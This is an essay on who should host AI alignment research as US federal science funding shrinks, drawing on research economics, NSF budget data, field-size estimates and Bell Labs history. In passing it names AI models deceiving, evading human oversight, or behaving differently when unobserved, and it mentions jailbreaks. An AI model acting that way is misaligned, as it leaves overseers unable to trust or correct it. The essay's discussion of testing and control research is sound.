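# Which institutions should host AI alignment research as academic funding shrinks

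## What alignment research is and why markets may underpay for it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers the deliberate misuse of AI and the robustness of systems against faults and attacks. Alignment researchers work in universities, nonprofits, startups, a few government bodies, and frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. These institutions differ greatly in what researchers may study, which models they can access, and what they may publish.

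American universities have faced heavy pressure on their federal science funding since 2025. If they can support less alignment research, other institutions will have to take up that work or it won't get done. How much this matters depends partly on how much of the work companies would pay for anyway. Economists have long argued that companies pay for too little research in general, but this argument applies much more to some alignment research than to the rest.

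### Four kinds of work

Alignment theorists try to define what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned and to prove things about such systems, sometimes before anyone can build them. They might study whether an idealised agent would let its operators switch it off, or whether a weak judge could reliably supervise a stronger system. They produce definitions, proofs and arguments, and need little computing power.

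Research on training methods looks for ways to train a model so that it behaves as intended. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

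Interpretability is the effort to understand a model's internals. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than written by hand, so its builders cannot simply look up why it gave an answer. Interpretability researchers search a model's internal activity for patterns that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning, then alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes. For this they need access to the model itself, not just the ability to send it questions.

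In independent testing, people who do not work for the developer examine finished models for behaviour such as deception or evasion of human oversight, and report what they find. The four kinds of research overlap (a tester may use interpretability tools, for instance), but they differ in what they need from a host and in who has a reason to pay for them.

### How many people do it

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in McAleese's 2022 count, with another 500 or so in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese listed the technical organisations he knew of, 67 of them active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output. He described the final number for each as an intuitive guess. The technical count includes security startups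 and work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), so a count of alignment researchers alone by the same method would be lower.

McAleese's table, totalled by employer, shows roughly 90 of the 600 people at four large AI companies, 130 in university groups, 50 in British government bodies and 330 in nonprofits, training programmes and smaller companies. Organisations he filed under theory or "agent foundations" (the mathematics of idealised agents) employ only about a dozen people. Those he filed under evaluations employ 100, half of them at one government institute. Those he filed under interpretability employ about 120, but this includes all 40 people he attributed to Anthropic because he gave each organisation a single category.

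The company figures are probably the weakest. The table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which readers found surprisingly low; one thought that Google DeepMind's team alone had passed 40. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated because he had counted only teams that work on safety full-time. He had also judged size partly by research agendas and outputs, a method that makes companies that publish little look small. On another forum, readers named organisations that McAleese hadn't heard of. The academic count may also be too low. In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that university research had grown faster than the new organisations he had tracked for his earlier count.

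One reader noticed that the new dataset had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that McAleese's current figure of 600 was too low by 50 to 100 percent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. That inference is shaky, because some of the upward revision came from a cruder model that assigned each organisation's present size to every year since its founding. *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page, attributes a figure of several thousand to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, but that figure covers anyone working on major AI risks, a looser category. McAleese's growth rate of 21 percent a year would take his 600 to roughly 750 by the end of 2026. It seems safe to say that the true number was above 600 in 2025, but it is hard to be more precise.

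### Why companies underpay for research

The standard account of why markets neglect research comes from two economists who worked at or with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, around 1960. Richard Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, starts from the observation that basic research tends to be useful outside the area where it began. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes his remark that successful projects "very often have practical value in many fields." A company can use only a small part of what such a project finds unless it has a broad range of products. Nelson's example was the chemical company Du Pont, which supported Wallace Carothers's open-ended work on long-chain molecules, the work that led to nylon. Du Pont believed that almost any new chemistry would be valuable to it.

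A spillover is the value of a discovery that goes to people who did not pay for it. Appropriability is the share of the value that whoever paid can capture. Akcigit and colleagues estimated spillovers using data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. They found that companies active in more industries put a larger share of their research spending into basic work, as Nelson had expected, and built a model of the economy around that pattern. In the model, companies ignore 68 percent of the spillovers from basic research across industries when deciding what to invest. Surprisingly, the model's total research spending was not far below the ideal, but too much went to applied research and too little to basic research. These estimates come from a model of French industry, so the 68 percent figure should not be applied to AI. But the idea that a market can spend heavily on research and still fund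 the wrong kind will matter for alignment.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research from private companies, two of which are risk and the low cost of sharing information. Research is risky because nobody can predict its results from the money spent on it, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, which Arrow thought an imperfect solution. Information, once produced, costs little or nothing to pass on, so the best price for society is close to zero, but that price gives companies no reason to produce it.

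His third reason is that information leaks. Suppose a company runs elaborate tests and discovers that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property benefits from the discovery, as does a rival who reads about it and tests related metals. No patent system could collect payment from all of them. Employees also take what they know to new jobs. Selling the information directly is awkward too, because a buyer can't judge its value until he has learned it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it.

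Arrow concluded that the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as an input to more research. He added that, to the extent that a company captures the value of its findings, other people use them too little. Patents and secrecy can help pay for research, but they reduce how much others can use the results.

Economists define a public good by two properties: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and keeping others from using it is difficult or costly. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) applied both to ideas. A government doesn't necessarily have to produce a public good, and companies may produce some of it. The National Research Council stressed that the issue is quantity. Companies fund some exploratory research, partly to follow the frontier of a science and to understand their rivals' work. The economists Wesley Cohen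 and Daniel Levinthal named this ability to use outside research "absorptive capacity". But companies fund less exploratory research than they would if they could collect all the benefits.

### An example with three companies

Suppose a safety technique costs 10 to develop and is worth 6 to each of three companies. Together they would gain 18, so it is worth developing. But a company that paid for it alone would spend 10 to gain 6, so none of them will develop it alone.

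The three companies could split the cost, each paying 3.33 and coming out 2.67 ahead. But two of them could also cover it at 5 each and still gain 1 apiece, while the third would get its full 6 for nothing once the technique is public. Each company would therefore rather let the other two pay, which is called free-riding. If all three wait for the others, nobody develops the technique.

If the finder can license the technique to the other two companies for 4 each, it has its own 6 plus 8 in fees, or 14 against a cost of 10, so it goes ahead. The other two pay 4 for something worth 6 to them, and all three companies use the technique. But if one of the two copies the technique without paying, the finder takes in 10 and only breaks even. If both do, it gets only its own 6 and loses 4. The finder therefore profits only if it can make the others pay, which Arrow doubted.

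The finder's other way to capture the value is to keep the technique secret. The other two companies then go without it, and 12 of the possible 18 is never created. Secrecy alone would not pay, since the finder still gets only 6, less than the 10 it spent. It can become profitable if exclusive use also wins customers from the other two. If those customers are worth another 9, the finder makes 15, compared with 14 from licensing. But its rivals lose that 9, so the three companies together have spent 10 to gain 6. The rivals could in principle offer more for a licence to avoid losing those customers, but they would be bidding for a technique they had not seen.

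Economists call that transfer of customers "business stealing". The National Research Council thought it could lead companies to spend too much on research, as could crowding into the same promising area and racing to be first. It judged that, despite all three, the general presumption should still be that companies spend too little. Because AI companies race each other openly, that judgment may be right about total research spending in AI but wrong about particular kinds of work.

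### Some alignment research pays for itself

Markets are less likely to underpay for alignment research that improves products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning goals from human preferences, because people often cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do. Human judges watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. From about 900 of these choices, the robot learned to do a backflip. Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. They reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the company's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT, and other developers adopted it.

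The spillovers were large because OpenAI had published the method and its rivals could use it, but OpenAI paid for it anyway. In the terms of the example, the technique had become worth more than 10 to a single company, so it mattered little who else got it for free. Research of this sort doesn't need a special host, since any company that sells AI models has reason enough to do it.

The market rewards the part of alignment that customers notice. Customers quickly notice when a model ignores their instructions, but they are much less likely to notice whether it would behave the same way if it could tell that nobody was checking. A company that solved this problem might find it hard to charge for the solution. Commercial success with RLHF is therefore weak evidence that companies will pay for alignment research in general. Akcigit and colleagues found overinvestment in applied research, and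 the same pattern may exist within alignment.

Theory is near the other end, close to a pure case of what Arrow described. Its results serve mainly as material for other researchers, and their value, if any, may show up years later in somebody else's system. A proof is also nearly impossible to license. Interpretability is harder to place because a company might buy a tool that lets engineers find and fix a fault in a model, but anyone can use a general finding about how models represent concepts as soon as it is published.

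Independent testing has a different problem, which is that developers don't want to pay for unwelcome results. A developer may well pay for a test that its model passes, because the result reassures customers. An unwelcome result is most valuable to users and the public, who can read it for free once the tester publishes it. Such a result may improve the tester's reputation, but it brings in no sales revenue, and a tester who depends on developers' fees has an obvious reason to be lenient. There is little direct evidence for this argument, which rests mostly on incentives. The closest parallel in the older literature is the technical standard. A standard becomes more valuable as more people use it, so its owner does best to give it away, and the National Research Council thought that single companies would therefore often not bother to design one. A shared test for deception in AI models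 would have the same property.

### Is safety a global public good?

A stronger claim, now common in international discussions of AI, is that safety is a global public good, like a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument. If an AI system could cause harm across borders, measures that prevent the harm protect everyone, including people in countries that contributed nothing. The company that takes those measures bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Companies and governments can each wait for someone else to pay, so too little is spent on safety overall.

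This seems right about the outcome, because nobody can sell the absence of a catastrophe to some people and withhold it from their neighbours. But a public good is sometimes provided despite free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which some member gains enough to pay for the good whatever the others do. If one of the three companies in the example valued the technique at 12, it would develop it even if the other two contributed nothing. They apply the idea to powerful states. It could equally apply to a frontier company that would lose a great deal if its model misbehaved, though the company would still weigh only its own losses and not everyone else's.

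The claim that safe AI is a public good is much weaker for the research meant to produce it. Researchers and computing power are scarce, so whoever uses them leaves less for others. Any number of people can use a finding, but its owner can shut them out for a time, which makes it what economists call a club good, like an academic journal behind a subscription. Safety work is also hard to separate from work on capability. RLHF makes a model both more obedient and more useful, so a company has a commercial reason to hold back the next such method. A government may have a military reason to do the same. Blomquist and colleagues note that countries might keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

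They expect restrictions on knowledge to wear off, partly because AI researchers have traditionally published their papers and code openly. But companies can abandon that practice, and some have begun to. So an alignment result becomes a public good when somebody publishes it, and whether anybody does depends largely on who employed the researcher.

### Five questions for any host

Arrow concluded that a government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance much research. He treated who should carry it out as a separate question. He mentioned universities, contracts with individuals, and institutes that industry, government and philanthropy might pay for together, and he worried about how a public funder would choose among proposals.

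In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he and Arrow had taken too thin an approach to research, looking at it mainly through the failures of markets. Showing that companies do a job badly does not explain why a university would do it well. In 1959 he had preferred universities because their researchers had the motive and habit of publishing openly, but he had not foreseen that they would start to patent their discoveries on a large scale. In one case he describes, a company held an exclusive licence to a patent on research from Johns Hopkins University. A competitor had developed a working process before the company did, but it lost in court and effectively closed down. Nelson argued that one has to look at how research is funded, who does it and on what terms.

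For alignment research that comes down to five questions.

- Who pays? The answer shows whose benefits count. A company will pay for what it can capture, while a government or a donor can pay for spillovers if it chooses to.
- Who picks the questions? This need not be the payer. A grant can leave the choice to the researcher, and a salary often does not.
- What access do researchers have? Arrow supposed that individuals could do a good deal of research if someone rented them the equipment. A frontier model is equipment of an unusual kind, because its owner may let outsiders send it questions and still refuse to let them inspect or retrain it. Theorists hardly need such access. Interpretability researchers can do little without a model to open up.
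- What do they publish, and who can stop them? A host can fund excellent work and still leave everyone else without it.
- How long does the arrangement last? The National Research Council observed that long-term research is exposed to commercial pressure to move people onto existing products. Grants run out too, and a legislature can cut a budget in a single year, while a line of theory may need ten years before anyone can tell whether it was worth having.

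## American universities after the cuts of 2025 and 2026

When Nelson favoured universities in 1959, he assumed that somebody would pay them to do research that companies would not fund. In the United States, that has mostly been the federal government, and in mathematics and computer science chiefly the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF funds basic research in most fields outside medicine. About 80 percent of its research and education money goes to colleges and universities, according to Widder's *IMHO* (2026).

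Since 2025 the president has requested drastic cuts to NSF's budget, but Congress has kept appropriations nearly flat. The amount NSF awards in new grants has fallen much further than its appropriations. The money it takes back by cancelling old grants is a separate figure, and all four are easy to confuse.

### What Congress appropriated

President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), 57 percent less than the $9.06 billion Congress had approved for 2025. In January 2026, the House and Senate passed a compromise that largely rejected the proposed science cuts, as Eos reported in *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). NSF got $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before.

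For 2027 the administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget. It requested $3.96 billion, about 55 percent below the 2026 level, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship (NSF, *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*, 2026). In May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for $7 billion (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate committee did not publish its draft until November. McKenzie (2026) described it as a modest increase in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, and the total is $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The table compares these figures with those for 2026. The figures for the two 2026 bills come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

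| Fiscal year | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Final appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $4.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion | Undecided on 5 December 2026 |

A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. The House committee also proposed $7 billion the year before, but Congress ended up close to the Senate's figure, so another budget near $8.75 billion seems more likely than a deep cut.

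NSF estimated that under its 2027 budget request it would fund 8 percent of competitive proposals, compared with 19 percent in 2025. This includes proposals for fellowships, equipment and conferences. For research grants alone, the success rate would fall from 18 to 7 percent and the number of grants from 5,800 to 2,100. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports a fall from 19 to 7 percent, but this compares the 2025 rate for all competitive proposals with the 2027 rate for research grants. The 2027 figures are forecasts that assume a budget Congress has already rejected once.

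### What NSF awarded

In fiscal 2025 NSF made 8,377 competitive awards, 21 percent fewer than in 2024 according to AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers. Awards fell further the next year. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports data from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants. By mid-September 2026 NSF had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. (The 2025 figure is higher than the full-year total above, evidently because Grant Witness counts some awards that NSF leaves out.) NSF had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion.

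After the fiscal year ended, the New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026). NSF did not have to return its unspent money to the Treasury that year, so universities may still receive some of it. But students whom laboratories could not afford to take on in 2026 have probably gone elsewhere.

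The cancelled grants are a separate loss, although one estimate of their value is also $1.4 billion. Granted AI (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weak source, counts 1,752 active NSF grants that the administration terminated in April and May 2025. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) mentions thousands of cancellations in 2025, but across NSF and the National Institutes of Health together. Cancelling a grant does more damage than rejecting an application because the laboratory has already hired people to do the work.

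Universities have also lost money because of shifts within NSF's research budget, even though the total looks flat. Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026. Widder found that in NSF's plan for 2026, the six directorates that support the traditional disciplines, including computing, lost $860 million, or 16 percent. All six fell more than 5 percent below their 2024 levels, although Congress had told NSF not to let any directorate fall that far. The directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46 percent over the same period, and in 2025 it had paid 41 percent of its budget to small businesses.

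Widder, who has spent his career making the case for NSF, reports that the agency lost about a third of its workforce between January 2025 and September 2026. In April 2026 the White House fired NSF's entire governing board. The agency still had only an acting director in September, and AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) described its leadership as in doubt again.

### The hold on four universities

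On 9 April 2026, NSF's grants office marked Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale in its database with "Future Awards to Organization on Hold." Garisto (2026) found in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that the office was holding 33 proposals from researchers at the four universities or their collaborators. Independent reviewers and NSF managers had already approved the proposals. The office normally took about ten days to finalise a grant, but it had held these for an average of 91. NSF staff told Garisto that the agency reserves such holds for extreme cases, such as a university that closes or fails an audit.

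The four universities had received 13 new grants by late May, compared with 218 in all of 2024. The hold explains only part of this difference, because the first figure covers less than a full year, and a 43-day government shutdown and a late budget had slowed NSF's grants to everyone. Still, Duke and Harvard received no new grants between 9 April and the first reports of the hold. NSF gave no reason, and the White House denied acting against the four. On 28 May NSF removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale, and staff said it had released a few grants.

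NSF had already terminated about 75 percent of its research grants to Harvard in 2025, and a federal judge ruled that September that this was illegal. So even a university that wins in court can't count on steady grants, which is a serious weakness in a host for alignment research that may take a decade.

### Who chooses the research

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that total federal research funding would decline in 2027. He also promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science, to come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money is for research awards, datasets and facilities. Because it is meant to speed up science with AI, little of it seems likely to reach people who study whether AI systems behave as intended.

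Kratsios also defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. He argued that the current system produces too few groundbreaking ideas. Thousands of scientists have objected. According to AIP, a provision in the stopgap law was blocking the rule as of late November, so the December budget deadline could also affect whether the rule takes effect.

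Quinn (2026), in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*, suggests that because Congress kept refusing to cut the science budget, the administration began to redirect it instead, partly towards research outside universities through an NSF programme called X-Labs. If that is right, a university can lose federal support even in a year when Congress protects the total.

### How much of this reaches alignment research

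NSF's summary tables show $965 million in AI spending in 2025 and $655 million in the 2027 request. These totals include education and computing facilities, and the tables give no separate figure for alignment. The same request would cut the computer science directorate's funding by 63 percent.

The NSF programme closest to AI alignment was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the agency launched in 2023 with the donor Open Philanthropy. It offered about $20 million for research on AI systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. The overview and summary tables of NSF's 2027 budget request do not mention it. This does not prove that the work has stopped, because NSF could easily have folded such a small programme into a larger one. Even at its height, the programme was a tiny part of NSF's spending on AI.

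The cuts probably affect alignment research most through students. NSF supported about 40,200 graduate students in 2025 and expected to support 13,000 under the 2027 budget request. The number of postdoctoral researchers it supports would fall from 4,500 to 1,000. These numbers cover every field NSF funds, and it supports only about 4 percent of American graduate students in science and engineering. A computer science department that loses NSF money may be able to keep its alignment students on university funds, company gifts or philanthropic grants, but a mathematics department may find that harder.

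The university hold probably did less harm to alignment research than its fame suggests. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* names Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and none of them was on NSF's list. ETO's definition of safety was broad and included topics such as algorithmic fairness, so its data are only a rough guide to where alignment researchers work.

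ETO also found that 40 percent of the safety articles had American authors, 19 percent European and 12 percent Chinese. Some universities in other countries depend less on project grants than American ones do. British universities receive both project grants and block grants for research, which depend on periodic reviews of its quality. German states pay for most of their universities' core budgets, so a professor can lose a project grant and still have a salary and perhaps an assistant. Governments can cut core budgets too, but those cuts usually spread across a university and give officials less control over which projects survive.

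### Who writes the papers

A research team recently studied more directly who does safety research. The team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted from 2019 onwards. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was placed in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

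About a third of the safety papers are about attacks on models and defences against them, so alignment's share is smaller than 8.3 percent. The largest topics were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. The boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, and the language model had access only to abstracts. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

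The team then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026. Papers with a link increased thirtyfold in those seven years, while papers without one rose from 4 to 804.

Many of those 804 papers probably came from universities, but the study does not prove it. A paper without a link could come from a company the team had not listed, and the team estimated that it had missed about 10 percent of the affiliations with organisations it did list. The list also includes some academic bodies, such as Mila, a university-linked institute in Montreal that led 46 papers over the whole period by a generous count.

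Given these numbers, most people who wrote the 2026 papers can't be among the 600 full-time technical researchers in McAleese's estimate. That estimate excludes a machine learning professor who writes one safety paper a year, or a doctoral student who writes one and moves on. If much of the field's growth came from such people, a cut to ordinary computer science grants could reduce alignment research even if no safety programme lost funding.

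There is no sign of that reduction yet. The conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 without counting NeurIPS, more than two-fifths of the total since 2019. But a paper that appears in 2026 often depends on a student whose grant funding began two or three years earlier, so any effect of the missing awards would show up later.

The conference data also allow a crude guess at NSF's spending on alignment. If safety researchers had received 8.3 percent of NSF's AI money in 2025, matching their share of papers in 2026, they would have got about $80 million. NSF probably spent well below that on alignment, since much of its AI money pays for education and facilities, and alignment is only part of safety research. It may well have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on alignment-related work without calling it that, though this guess could be far off.

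*What holds AI safety together?*, a much smaller study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, mapped co-authorship across 200 hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more of them than any university, but elite universities ranked higher on a measure that rewards collaboration with well-connected institutions. Company researchers seemed to collaborate more among themselves.

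The students also measured how often each author lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. Authors with several affiliations made up less than 10 percent of the population but more than 60 percent of the top quarter on this measure. Most of these people had moved between sectors mid-career.

Readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One noted that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185. Fellows in such programmes often name their university on a paper even when they did the work elsewhere, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students accepted that this might have happened. The students had also drawn on reading lists from Berkeley and Harvard, which may favour academic authors. The result suggests that company researchers work mainly with each other, but it is weak evidence for the importance of universities.

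### The case for universities

The oldest argument for universities is that academics choose their own questions. A tenured professor can spend ten years on a definition of alignment that no manager would have approved, and needs little more than a salary and a few students. This freedom suits theory well, but researchers who need grants have less of it because reviewers influence which questions they pursue. The average NSF research grant in 2025 paid about $192,000 a year for three years, so a group that depends on such grants has to propose work that can show results in that time. If political appointees start to choose the grants, academics will keep this freedom mainly for work that costs almost nothing.

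Training is harder to replace. Each company would rather someone else paid to train alignment researchers, since they may leave for a rival. Member companies hire about 30 percent of the students at the research centres that NSF runs jointly with industry. Even if every alignment project moved into a company, companies would still need people who had learned to do research. Companies and nonprofits can train some of them, but neither usually gives a student five years to learn.

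Another argument for universities is open publication, which was Nelson's original reason for preferring them. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, add that society needs people independent of concentrated power to check what AI companies report. They think universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research and making results reproducible. That would make universities well suited to independent testing, although universities also accept money from AI companies.

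Universities also employ psychologists, economists and philosophers, whom alignment researchers need when they study how people supervise AI systems, but the departments do not work together much. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71 percent of them academics. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than other respondents did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Respondents named time, money and access to participants as the main obstacles to such studies. The sample came largely from one conference and included many people who do not work on alignment, but the results fit the complaint that universities often fail to use their range of expertise.

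### The case against

Critics say that academic careers reward quick papers. A doctoral student needs several publications to get a job, and there is a big conference deadline every few months, so it makes sense to pick projects that are certain to finish in time. A slow attempt at a hard problem may produce nothing to show a hiring committee. Chesterman and Loy worry that AI will make this worse, because language models make it easier to produce more papers and to hide poor work in them.

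The conference study offers some support. Of 2,328 safety papers, the model put only 27 under agent foundations and 9 under control, which is research on keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Only 5 were about "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it. But control and model organisms are young subjects, the model could assign each paper only one topic, and researchers in all three areas often publish elsewhere, so the low counts are better evidence of what conferences accept than of what academics work on.

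Companies have deadlines too. At universities, tenure protects professors from this pressure, but not the students who do most of the experiments. The incentive therefore seems a real problem for long empirical projects and a smaller one for theory, where a professor can work alone.

The second complaint is that universities lose their best people to companies. Chesterman and Loy argue that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. They point to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two researchers at DeepMind. The evidence is thinner for alignment. The co-authorship study found many people who had moved between academia and industry, but it does not report how many moved in each direction.

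Departures also have some benefits. The people who had moved between sectors connected the rest of the network, and someone who leaves for a company may do more useful alignment work there. But departures harm teaching, because a researcher who moves to a company stops supervising doctoral students, and may also stop publishing. NSF's cuts make leaving more tempting, because a young professor with a 7 or 8 percent chance of a grant would have to spend much more time writing proposals.

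The third complaint is about access to models. Chesterman and Loy note that as companies keep their best models proprietary, academics find it harder to examine them, reproduce results or challenge them. This hinders interpretability research most. Some developers do let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers set by training), so a university group can inspect and retrain those models as it likes, and much good interpretability research needs nothing more. But some behaviours appear only in the most capable systems, and some research asks whether a particular company's model is safe. A university can do that work only if the company gives its researchers access, and a larger NSF grant would not change that.

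## Bell Labs: research paid for by a telephone monopoly

Researchers inside a company don't have to ask outsiders for access to its technology. But if Nelson and Arrow were right, the company has little reason to pay for research that mostly benefits others. The best-known exception is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell, and one of them, Claude Shannon, founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels.

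AT&T funded Bell Labs with revenue from its near-monopoly on telephone service, at prices that regulators approved. The arrangement lasted almost sixty years, far longer than most research funding does. Its drawbacks were that AT&T could keep competitors out and delay using what its own researchers had found.

### How telephone bills paid for research

AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, in which local operating companies ran regional telephone service, AT&T ran the long-distance lines, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. In 1956 the group controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). By 1974 it had a million employees. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and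 Schnitzer, 2022) puts its revenue that year at 1.7 percent of American GDP, a larger share than Apple or Alphabet had in 2020.

Most of the operating companies supported Bell Labs by paying a levy on their service revenue, approved by state regulators, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). In 1982 the operating companies paid $464.5 million for fundamental research and systems engineering. Telephone users ultimately bore the cost. A few pennies of every dollar they spent on toll calls went to research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric, according to Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*.

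Regulators let a telephone company charge enough to cover its approved costs plus a fixed return on the capital it had invested. Suppose a company has invested $200, may earn 8 percent on it, and has other costs of $84. It may collect $100 from its customers, which covers the $84 and leaves $16 in profit. If it then spends $1 on research and the regulators accept the expense, it may collect $101. Its profit is still $16, and its customers pay 1 percent more. A company with competitors can't count on raising its prices like this, so the $1 comes out of its profit unless the research pays off. Regulators took time to adjust prices and could reject an expense, so a telephone company was less certain to recover its research spending than this example suggests.

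This made spillovers much easier to tolerate. In the earlier example, none of the three companies alone would pay for the technique, but a regulated monopoly could develop it and recover the cost through its rates. It would also lose little if others used the result, since hardly anyone could compete for its telephone customers.

The levy also made long projects affordable. The National Research Council judged that it more than covered the cost of open-ended research for almost six decades. In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1 percent of all the scientists and engineers in the United States. A group that depends on three-year NSF grants can't commit to such long projects.

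### Who chose the questions

Managers chose the general direction of research and defined it broadly. When Bell Labs opened in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electrical communication. Harold Arnold, its first head of research, listed fields from organic chemistry to psychology and meteorology. AT&T assumed that its business was so large that some part of it would eventually find a use for basic science. Nelson explained Du Pont's support for Carothers the same way.

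The transistor is a good example of what this allowed. Managers encouraged the physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain to study the physics of semiconductor surfaces. More than a year later, in November 1947, the two made a chance discovery that led to the first transistor, a small device that switches and amplifies electric current. The research was basic, but their employer had an obvious use for the result because the telephone network depended on amplifiers made from bulky, unreliable vacuum tubes.

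Researchers at Bell Labs could also work with the engineers who ran the network. University researchers from around the world often spent summers or sabbaticals at the laboratory, doing exploratory work that, in the National Research Council's view, they could not have done elsewhere.

Such a broad search produced much that AT&T did not use. A federal investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of them. The other research could still have value, but only if someone outside AT&T used it.

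### What Bell published about the transistor

Bell kept the transistor secret for about half a year, filed for patents in June 1948, and announced the invention on 1 July. The patents appeared in 1950 and 1951. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes how Bell also taught others about the transistor. In 1951, Bell held a meeting for people working on military uses. In April 1952, it spent nine days teaching more than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies how transistors worked and how to make them. Bell also published books based on these meetings, and engineers nicknamed the books "Ma Bell's cookbook".

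More than 30 companies then bought licences. Each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, or about $245,000 in recent dollars. Bell charged 5 percent of a transistor's selling price at first and 2 percent from 1953. It waived royalties for hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on them. One licensee, the struggling young company that became Sony, had a hit with pocket radios within a few years. Another sent Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit.

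To measure the effect, Nagler and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited 72 of Bell's transistor patents. They compared this with the count for patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1952. After the licensing began, yearly citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. Almost half of the extra citations came from other fields of technology.

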